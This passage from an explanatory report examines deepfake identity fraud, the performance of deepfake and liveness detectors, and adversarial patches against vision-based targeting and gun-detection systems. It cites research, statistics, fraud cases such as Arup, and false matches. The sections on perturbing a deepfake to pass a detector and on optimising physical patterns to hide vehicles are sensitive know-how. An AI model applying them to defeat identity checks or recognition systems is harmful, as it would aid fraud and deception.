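Most of the passive systems were convenient but let too many attacks through. The exception, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% and rejected 4.8%. Another active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the department's 5% limit. At that rate, a bank with 100,000 honest applicants would reject about 6,000 of them.

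The table doesn't show that active tests are better in general. The two groups faced different procedures, as a supplier explains in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). The passive systems judged samples that the testers had collected earlier, while the active systems went through the whole process with real users. Six systems are also too few to support firm conclusions about a whole class of products.

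Results varied even more in the department's previous test. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median system missed only 2% of screen and printout attacks, but one missed 88%. Results also varied considerably by smartphone model. A customer who knows that a bank uses liveness detection therefore knows very little about how well it works.

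All these figures are for presentation attacks, so a system that stopped every mask and screen in the laboratory might still accept a video from a virtual camera.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

A service can also run a deepfake detector, a model trained to recognise traces of synthesis or editing in the media. In principle this works against both kinds of attack, because the traces may remain however the fake is submitted.

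Researchers usually measure detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 (or 100%), and guessing gives 0.5.

Detectors do very well on laboratory collections and much worse on fakes found in circulation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on material that circulated in 2024, collected from social media and users of deepfake detection services. It included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and since AUC can't exceed 1, a 50% fall leaves a detector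 at or below that level.

Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones, but none reached 90% accuracy or matched human forensic analysts, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung put the best commercial result at 82%. Three open-source models had reached only 61% to 69%, even after extra training, but Castaneda and colleagues raised one of them to 81% by choosing better training settings. Some of the apparent lead of commercial products may therefore have come from careful tuning.

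*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) focuses on identity verification. The researchers made more than 500,000 high-quality deepfake images with modern methods and tested existing detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors achieved an AUC above 60%, and the worst scored 50%. Sumsub, which hosts the code, sells identity checks and has an interest in showing that free detectors are poor. But the code and data are public, so others can repeat the test.

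One reason for the drop is that new generators leave different traces from those in the training data. Ordinary processing can also damage the traces, and *LITE* (2026) describes a marked fall in detector performance after social media platforms compress a picture. Some detectors may never have learned the right traces. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* notes that differences in compression and resolution distorted the results on GenImage, a widely used collection. If most of the genuine pictures in a collection are compressed and most of the fakes aren't, a detector can score well by recognising compression.

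The size of the drop varies. One detector in the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) fell from an AUC of about 99% on controlled data to 80% or 81% on the WildDeepfake collection. A bank might do better than these tests suggest, because its app controls the capture and can avoid the repeated compression of social media. But it might also do worse, because most people who post deepfakes online aren't trying to get past a bank's detector, while the people attacking a bank are.

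Even 82% accuracy would be far too low for a bank to reject applicants automatically. If 100 of 100,000 applicants used a deepfake, and the detector were right 82% of the time for both genuine and fake pictures, it would catch 82 deepfakes and flag 17,982 honest applicants.

### Hiding a fake with a small disturbance

A forger who turns a deepfake into an adversarial example has to lower the detector's score and still keep the picture close enough to the victim's. If x is the fake and δ is the disturbance, the attacker looks for a small δ that reduces

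F(x + δ) + λ · d(x + δ, victim)

where F is the detector's score for "fake", d is the distance between the embeddings of the disturbed picture and the victim's photo, and λ sets how much the match counts.

The matching threshold lets the attacker alter a fake somewhat without losing the match. Suppose the detector rejects any score above 0.5, and the matcher accepts distances below 0.6. A fake with a detector score of 0.8 and a distance of 0.4 matches the victim but fails the detector. The disturbance gets it past both checks if it lowers the detector's score to 0.5 or less and keeps the distance below 0.6.

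*VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of commercial and other deepfake image detectors, cites research in which such disturbances defeated detectors that had performed well. It concludes that accuracy on undisturbed images is an incomplete measure of a detector. The cited research doesn't show how often the method would beat a complete identity check, where the disturbance must also survive the app's resizing and compression. An outside attacker typically learns only whether the service accepted the application, and each new attempt may need another stolen document.

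Pirogov and Artemev found that JPEG compression or simple image enhancement, which require no knowledge of the detector, could greatly reduce a deepfake detector's performance. As with phishing and malware, a forger may therefore have little need for gradient-based attacks.

### Counting the deepfakes

Nobody knows what share of identity fraud involves deepfakes. The most widely quoted numbers come from companies that sell protection against deepfakes. Brightside, for example, reports that identity-verification vendors attribute about one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes, but advises readers to treat the figure with care. Brightside doesn't give the total number of attempts or explain how the vendors recognised the deepfakes, so a bank can't use the figure to work out how many of its own applicants are using them.

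The identity company Entrust reported in November 2026 that deepfake detections had risen by 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). The figure comes without the total number of checks. If a company doubled its checks in a year and the proportion of deepfakes its detector caught rose by a third, detections would rise by about 167% even if the share of applicants using deepfakes stayed the same.

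Police cases give firmer numbers, but only for groups that were caught. Brightside describes a case in which Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025. The group had used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, merging a fraudster's face with the cardholder's photo. About 30 applications succeeded, or roughly two in three, but a group that failed every time would have been less likely to attract a police investigation.

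Vendors' counts have the opposite bias because they include only the deepfakes that a system detected. Until ABN AMRO noticed a man's face next to a woman's identity document, its records would have listed the fraudulent accounts as ordinary new customers.

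## How do deepfakes persuade people to send money or grant access?

When a finance director orders a payment by phone or video call, often the only check is whether an employee recognises the director. An employee fooled by a deepfake of the director sends the money, and the bank carries out the payment because the employee is authorised to order it. This fraud doesn't require a model to make an error, whereas using a deepfake to open a bank account by phone means fooling the model that compares the customer's face with their identity document.

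People judge a face or voice by its likeness, but also by who is asking, whether the request makes sense and how awkward it would be to refuse. A fraudster can therefore make up for a mediocre fake with a good story. Unlike a face-matching model, an employee can call the director being impersonated to check, so the story usually includes a reason not to call.

### The Arup case

The best-known example is a fraud against the British engineering company Arup in January 2024. Hong Kong police announced the case in February without naming the victim. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, the South China Morning Post reported in *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

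According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the head office in Britain. The email invited the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The employee suspected phishing. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), which repeats the police account, says he dropped his doubts after the call because the people on it looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

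Everyone on the video call except the victim, an employee of a multinational company, was fake, senior police officer Baron Chan said in Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The "chief financial officer" spent most of the time telling the employee where to send money, then hurriedly ended the meeting, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The fraudsters continued with instant messages. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totaling about HK$200 million ($25.6 million at the exchange rate Construction Briefing used).

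The employee discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office, according to Construction Management's *Arup victim of multimillion deepfake scam*. Police received a report on 29 January. They had made no arrests when they announced the case and were still investigating in June.

The email had not convinced the employee, but the video call removed his suspicion. After that, ordinary text messages were enough to keep the payments going. The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each and took days, so he had plenty of time to call head office, but the supposed secrecy of the transactions gave him a reason not to.

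### A recording, not a conversation

Police say the video was pre-recorded. The fraudsters had downloaded public video and audio of the person they were imitating, some of it from YouTube, according to Chan, and used it to generate the fake meeting. According to the Hong Kong government, the employee and the fraudster didn't interact during the meeting.

The Arup fraudsters used a recording, which couldn't answer questions, so they needed a meeting in which the employee had no reason to ask any. It isn't unusual for a senior executive to give instructions and leave quickly. Hong Kong police now advise people to ask a caller to turn their head or to answer questions about the conversation. Either test would probably have exposed the Arup recording, though a live face swap might have passed the head-turn test.

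The Standard reports that the fraudsters also held one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff to add credibility. Those calls could have involved some live fakery, but the police accounts don't describe any.

In May 2024, a fraudster tried much the same method on an employee of a multinational trading company. According to the Hong Kong government, the employee received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer in Britain, followed by a video conference of nearly 30 minutes. Police believe the suspect played altered public footage during the conference. The impostor told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million.

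### Two voices on the phone

A cloned voice is easier to use than a fake video meeting, because the victim only has to answer the phone. In 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. According to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026), a caller using a clone of the chief executive's voice told an employee about a confidential deal and said that the company's lawyers would be in touch. Someone posing as a lawyer then called with the bank details.

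The alleged victims include a hospital system in Missouri, which lost nearly $5 million, and a British technology company, which reportedly lost about $11.5 million. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations.

Heaton argues that the second voice was meant to stop anyone from checking. It also seems to confirm the first. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that any such caller is fake. If the two callers were independent, the chance that both were fake would be only 1 in 100. But the same people arranged both calls, so if the chief executive is fake, the lawyer is too, and the chance that both are fake is still 1 in 10.

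Banks can also be victims. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the United Arab Emirates, made public in 2021, in which a bank manager approved a $35 million transfer after a call in the cloned voice of a senior executive, even though he had spoken to the real executive before. More recently, Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026). "AI messaging" could mean a cloned voice or just well-written text, so the case is better evidence that impersonators can deceive senior people than that cloned voices do.

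An impostor who calls a company's help desk usually wants access rather than money. If the staff reset an employee's password for the caller, the caller can log in as that employee. Help desk staff in a large company may never have spoken to the employee, in which case cloning the employee's voice adds little if the caller already sounds confident and knows a few personal facts.

Criminals who call a bank's customers and pose as its support staff don't need a deepfake, because the customers don't know what the staff sound like. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints from the public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists $359.7 million in losses from account takeovers, based on about 4,700 complaints. It links these to warnings about criminals who impersonate financial support staff.

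### Applicants for remote jobs

Interviewers in remote job interviews have to judge whether applicants can do the job and whether they are who they claim to be, but they mostly prepare to judge ability. An impostor who gets the job receives a laptop, a password and permission to use the network, so an intrusion detection system has to distinguish the intruder from the rest of the staff.

The FBI describes job interviews in which applicants used altered voices, possibly deepfakes. Their lip movements on camera didn't fully match the speech, and sometimes a cough or sneeze was audible but not visible. The FBI thinks the aim is generally to get into private computer networks, which is why these complaints involve little direct financial loss. In 2025 it published two warnings about North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. One of the warnings concerned workers who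 stole data and demanded money for it.

The FBI reports almost $13 million in losses from employment scams involving AI in 2025, but this figure is a poor measure of how often companies hire fake applicants. The FBI defines employment fraud as a case in which someone believes they have a legitimate job and loses money, so most of the victims are probably job seekers cheated by fake employers. A company whose new employee secretly copies its files might not report any loss.

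### Can people hear the difference?

Someone who hears a cloned voice has to judge both whether it belongs to the right person and whether it is real. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these judgments separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They recorded 220 people and used a commercial service from ElevenLabs to clone each voice from only two short recordings. The clips they played to listeners averaged about five seconds.

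In the first test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't mention AI to the listeners. When the two clips came from different people, the researchers used voice embeddings to pick speakers who sounded alike, so the task wouldn't be too easy.

| Pair of clips | Median share of pairs that a listener judged to be the same person |
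|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding people | 11.1% |

The listeners were good at telling real people apart, but they mostly mistook the clones for the originals. The widely quoted figure of about 80% comes from this result.

In the second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time, half of them clones, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About one in five listeners identified clones no better than if they had guessed.

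A newer and larger study got a similar result for commercial clones. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with fakes from 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of all fakes but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can buy.

Müller and Choong also compared their results with a 2021 study that used the same game.

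| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes recognised as fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices recognised as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The players had become worse at telling real speech from fake, probably because the fakes had improved. The researchers conclude instead that people haven't become worse at hearing fakes but now distrust real speech more. Distrust alone would have led players to call more clips fake and so catch more of the fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. The real clips may also have been harder to recognize as real in 2026, since they came from several collections, including one of recordings found online.

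Practice seems to help a little. Players who were shown the correct answer each time got 67% of clips right in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. But most players soon stopped, and those who carried on may have been better from the start. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech without making them better at recognising it. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) report in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people who are good at spotting fake faces aren't necessarily good at spotting fake voices.

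Results for video vary more. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people were only slightly better than chance at telling real from fake videos of people talking, and one in which they recognised fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. People may have done better with the speeches because most of them know politicians' voices and manner.

A real call differs from these tests in ways that could help or hurt the victim. An employee may know the boss's voice well, whereas listeners in the first test had heard the speaker for only a few seconds. An employee can also keep the caller talking. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for spontaneous answers. They suggest asking open-ended questions, but the spontaneous clips also tended to be longer, so it isn't clear whether spontaneity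 or length helped.

On the other hand, the listeners only had to listen, while an employee is thinking about an urgent payment and usually has no reason to suspect a fake. Even an alert employee would face the same base-rate problem as intrusion detection, because most calls from the boss are genuine. If 10 calls in 10,000 were fake and employees judged them all as accurately as the listeners in the second test, they would catch about six fakes and wrongly suspect more than 3,200 genuine calls. No company could work like that for long, so its staff would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

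### What the FBI counts

The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to include losses from AI-related crime, as KTVU noted in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). These losses came to $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the IC3.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
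| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

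Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into sending a payment, is the closest match to the Arup case. Despite its name, the category also covers phone and video calls. Romance and confidence fraud includes "distress" calls, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. People reported losing over $5 million to these calls in 2025. The full breakdown lists more types than the table, but it still adds up to less than the totals in the last row, at about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

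The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI, so the number of these complaints is not a count of deepfakes. The label could also cover a chatbot that writes love letters or a fake investment in an "AI trading" program. It misses victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic and includes people who blame AI for an ordinary impersonation.

The FBI takes the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most investment fraud doesn't use AI.

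The FBI's figure for payment fraud against companies is probably too low. The New York prosecutors allege losses of $129 million in a single scheme over about two years, more than four times what businesses reported to the IC3 for all AI-related email compromise in 2025. Some of the victims were outside the United States, and others may have gone straight to the police or told nobody.

### Why totals for "deepfake fraud" disagree

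Investigators often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. In July 2026, somebody in Hong Kong lost more than HK$10 million after receiving voice messages from their father's WhatsApp account, which a fraudster had taken over. The voice and way of speaking were so like the father's that the victim kept sending money until their savings ran out. According to the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社) report *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026), police warned only that fraudsters may use AI to fake a voice. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to count the case as deepfake fraud.

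Hong Kong police began keeping separate statistics on deepfake fraud in 2023 and had recorded only three cases by the end of May 2024: the Arup fraud, the similar one in May, and a group that used face swaps to apply for online loans. The legislator who asked for the figures had cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong within a year. Both could be right if the study counted attempts that identity-check companies detected and the police counted crimes they learned of.

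Other official figures are much larger because they cover all fraud. Hong Kong police recorded more than 29,000 frauds in the first eight months of 2026, with losses of HK$5.2 billion, according to a local news report, *詐騙案首佔香港罪案半數* (陳, 2026). In Britain, authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making a bank transfer, led to losses of just over £450 million in 2024. Jagtiani and colleagues, citing the banking association UK Finance, note that losses fell by 2% from the year before and the number of cases by 20%. Deepfakes may have become more common in these frauds, but they did not increase total losses.

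The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks about deepfake fraud in an alert, FinCEN (2024). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024) says the agency had seen a spike in suspicious activity reports that described suspected deepfakes. Banks file these reports on suspicion, so the reports can include failed attempts and customers who did nothing wrong. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026) gives a total of $12.7 billion for suspected activity over roughly two years, while the FBI's figure of $7.2 billion in 2025 counts losses that victims reported. Both figures cover cryptocurrency investment fraud, whether or not it involved deepfakes.

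Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast by Shufti, a company that sells identity checks. Nearly all of the projected growth depends on one steep forecast, for forged documents. If Shufti's total for 2025 is 100, documents account for 11.9 and are projected to rise about fortyfold, to 475. Everything else combined would grow from 88 to about 120, a rise of 36%. The headline figure does not measure phone calls in which fraudsters pose as executives.

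Figures can also change as people repeat them. Jagtiani and colleagues give the Arup loss as HK$25 million ($3.2 million), about an eighth of the actual amount, apparently because someone read 25 million US dollars as Hong Kong dollars. The alleged $129 million fraud became $190 million in a headline in the Australian magazine Information Age, *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), presumably because the magazine was counting in Australian dollars.

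## Why do AI systems misclassify targets?

Armed forces use learned models to find vehicles, weapons and buildings in pictures from drones and satellites. Schools and police forces use similar models to look for guns or wanted people in camera footage. When such a system gets a target wrong, the cause is usually one of these:

- Optimised patterns. Somebody computed a design that fools the model and put it in the scene.
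- Ordinary camouflage and decoys, which armies used long before AI.
- Conditions absent from training, such as snow or an odd viewpoint.
- Stale or wrong target data. The model may recognise a building correctly while the record of who uses it is years out of date.

### From picture to decision

A typical system has three stages. Detection finds the parts of a picture that probably contain an object. Many detectors give each part an objectness score, which estimates how likely it is to contain one. Classification then assigns a label, such as "truck" or "tank". Tracking links the detections in successive frames, so that the operator sees one moving truck rather than a new truck in each frame.

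If detection misses a tank, the later stages never process it and the operator gets no alert. A classification error is easier to catch, because the tank still appears on the screen under the wrong label. A tracking error can attach the right label to the wrong vehicle, for example when a bus overtakes an army lorry and the system swaps their tracks.

Tracking can also repair errors, but it protects better against chance errors than against an attacker. If a detector misses a tank in 30% of frames at random, it will miss five frames in a row only about 0.24% of the time, so the tracker can bridge the gaps. But a pattern painted on the tank is there in every frame and may cause a miss in all five.

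In their 2026 review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple describe how an AI system's errors in perception carry through to its decisions and actions. They found no single defence that covers every layer of the system.

The last step is to decide whether the object is a threat or a lawful target, and the image often isn't enough to tell. A barracks and a school can look much alike from above, so the decision may depend on a years-old database entry.

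### Patterns that work from many angles

The adversarial examples described earlier changed the pixels of one picture. An attacker in the street can only change the object itself, and the change has to work even though the printer gets some of the colours wrong, the camera moves and the light shifts.

The usual solution is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once. If x is the object, δ is the pattern and t is one possible view of them (a distance, an angle, a level of brightness), the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

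E_t [ S(t(x + δ)) ]

where S is the detector's score for the object and E_t is the average over all the views. Suppose the detector reports anything that scores above 0.5. One pattern scores 0.1 from the front but 0.9 from either side, an average of 0.63. Another scores 0.4 from all three directions. The first is better in a single photograph, but the second hides the object from a moving camera.

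Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method in 2018 to make a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. The same year, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A classifier they had trained labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They cropped each frame to show only the sign, so the experiment tested classification but not detection.

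The printed eyeglass frames mentioned at the start of this report come from a 2016 study by Sharif and colleagues. A face-recognition system identified a man wearing one pair as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. The researchers photographed him indoors, away from windows, to keep the lighting steady.

Fooling an object detector requires a different attack, because the detector searches the whole picture for objects. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a printed patch that lowers the objectness score of the person holding it. With the patch pasted into photographs, a common person detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. The patch also worked on live video, but much less reliably when the holder tilted it or held it away from the middle of the body.

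### Cars seen from above

Aerial cameras are further away, so a pattern covers fewer pixels and haze can blur it. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested how well such patterns still work under these conditions. They attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 detector they had trained to find cars in overhead pictures, and assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector.

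The optimisation lowered the highest objectness score in each picture. It also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Woo and Lee compared a pattern on the car's roof with strips on the ground around the car, and both with random patterns of the same size.

They first pasted the patterns into photographs. Without any pattern, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2%. (This measure combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.)

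| Placement | Precision, random pattern | Precision, optimised pattern | Fall in objectness, random pattern | Fall in objectness, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 72.6% |
| Ground, three sides | 27.3% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 85.5% |
| Ground, two sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 67.4% |

Even the random patterns lowered precision a lot. On the roof, one cut it by 36 points, and optimising the pattern cut it by only another 14, so most of the effect on precision came from covering the roof with any pattern at all. Woo and Lee conclude that the drop comes mainly from the optimised design, which fits the objectness scores but not the precision figures for the roof.

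They then printed the patterns and filmed real cars. On a side street, filmed from about 40 metres up, the roof pattern reduced the car's objectness score to between 20% and 34% of normal, about the same as the digitally pasted version. The ground strips, which had worked best in the computer tests, reduced it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. In a car park filmed by a drone at about 60 metres, the roof pattern reduced the score to 21% in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. The paper's abstract gives only the better street result, the 20% to 34% range.

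A pattern that lowers the detector's score for a car hides the car only if the score falls below the detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a pattern that cuts the score by 75% brings it down to about 0.23, and the detector misses the car. A pattern that cuts the score by 25% brings it to about 0.68, and the detector still finds the car.

The outdoor tests covered three cars and about five minutes of video, and used an old detector that the attacker fully understood. An outsider attacking an unknown military system would presumably do worse. Training the pattern on simulated rain, fog and snow gave an ambiguous result. Woo and Lee say it didn't help, because the detector's objectness scores fell less. But the detector's precision was slightly lower with the weather-trained patterns in every comparison, which would make them the stronger attack.

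Infrared cameras register heat, so printed colours don't help much against them. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues used a board of small light bulbs to hide people from a thermal detector. The board cut the detector's average precision by 64 points in simulation and by 34 points in real video. A blank board of the same size cut it by 15 points in the video, so here too some of the effect came from covering the target. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that one patch could fool a visible-light detector and an infrared detector at the same time, so a second sensor is a weaker safeguard if the attacker knows about it.

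The examples above are all experiments. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) describes a hypothetical attack that causes a weapon system to identify the wrong target. The Cipher Brief published a former CIA official's scenario in which a pattern on enemy vehicles makes a drone classify them as civilian infrastructure. Neither describes a real case, though both an army that had such a pattern and an army that had been fooled by one would want to keep it secret.

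### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar scenes

Cheaper methods already give recognition models trouble. In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. A person can still recognise the planes in these pictures. But Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

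A Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is one developer's estimate, with no comparison to how many of the same targets a human pilot would find.

Decoys aim for the opposite error, in which a fake is taken for a real target, and they fool people too. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone crews had apparently spotted the copies and passed on the coordinates. Unless a model helped choose those targets, the copies fooled only people, and the case isn't evidence about AI. There may also be no error to correct when a model labels a good decoy a launcher, since the decoy has a launcher's shape and a camera records only the shape.

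A model can fail just as badly on things its developers never thought to include in its training. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes a test run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, who had seen how it was trained and chose approaches the training hadn't covered.

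Bad weather can cause errors even without an adversary. In Woo and Lee's experiment, simulated weather cut the detector's precision from 56.2% to 34.2% on pictures without any pattern. Weather seems to have had a similar effect on Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. Those figures are more than two years old and may not reflect Maven's current performance. They also leave out false alarms, which matter more when the system is used to target missiles.

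### DARPA's work on robust recognition

DARPA began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find defences that work against broad classes of attack, including physical ones.

GARD's most lasting products are probably its testing tools. It supported Armory, a platform that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. It also produced APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The programme had not found a general defence when DARPA ended it in 2024 and passed its results to the Pentagon's AI office.

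DARPA's next programme in this area, SABER, deals with systems that are close to use. The agency planned about two years of work, starting in 2025, to set up a team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles as an enemy would, with physical patterns, electronic interference and cyberattacks. The change of aim makes sense, because the published experiments mostly test old public detectors and don't show how a fielded system would perform. Outsiders may not learn much from SABER either, since a list of what defeats an American drone would help an opponent.

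### A snack bag and a false match

On 20 October 2025, an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had just finished a bag of Doritos. The system, made by Omnilert, scans footage from the school's ordinary security cameras. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, according to Allen. They handcuffed and searched him and found the crisp bag.

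By then, the school district's security staff had already reviewed the alert, seen no weapon and cancelled it. But the principal didn't realise they had cancelled it and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.

Omnilert acknowledged the false positive but said the process had worked as intended, because the system is designed to show people possible threats quickly. Allen said he had been holding the bag with two hands and one finger out. That may explain the model's mistake, but no investigator has published a technical account. Nothing suggests that anyone tried to fool the system.

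Guns are so rare in schools that false alerts are inevitable, and in most schools every alert will be false. If a school district has 5,000 cameras and each produces one false alarm in ten years, its staff will still have to deal with 500 a year, or nearly ten a week.

Face watchlists increase the risk of false matches because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on the list. Suppose the list has 1,000 faces and the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 comparisons, the most that NIST allows for identity checks. About 9.5% of innocent passers-by would then trigger a match. Police can set a much stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more suspects.

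Scott-Hayward notes that face recognition has been less accurate for women and people of colour, and that errors have led to false arrests. In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. They held him for about 30 hours. The state police had run a blurry still from the shop's camera against a photo database, and an old driving licence photo of Williams came up as a possible match.

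A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but hadn't been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams. Her choice wasn't independent evidence, because the search had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and anyone comparing the two would be likely to pick him. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer make arrests based on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

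Better models would help with both kinds of false alarm. Scott-Hayward cites a 2021 NIST test in which many face recognition systems showed no racial or gender bias. Still, Williams went to jail because police treated a lead as an identification.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same numbers and attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander testified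 only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

Many people immediately suspected AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite pictures, radar and intelligence reports in one program. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

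Public evidence about the cause points to old data, but most of it comes from anonymous officials. The school building once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite pictures that a fence had separated the two by 2016, and that the school later gained its own entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. But people briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target in the data it sent to CENTCOM.

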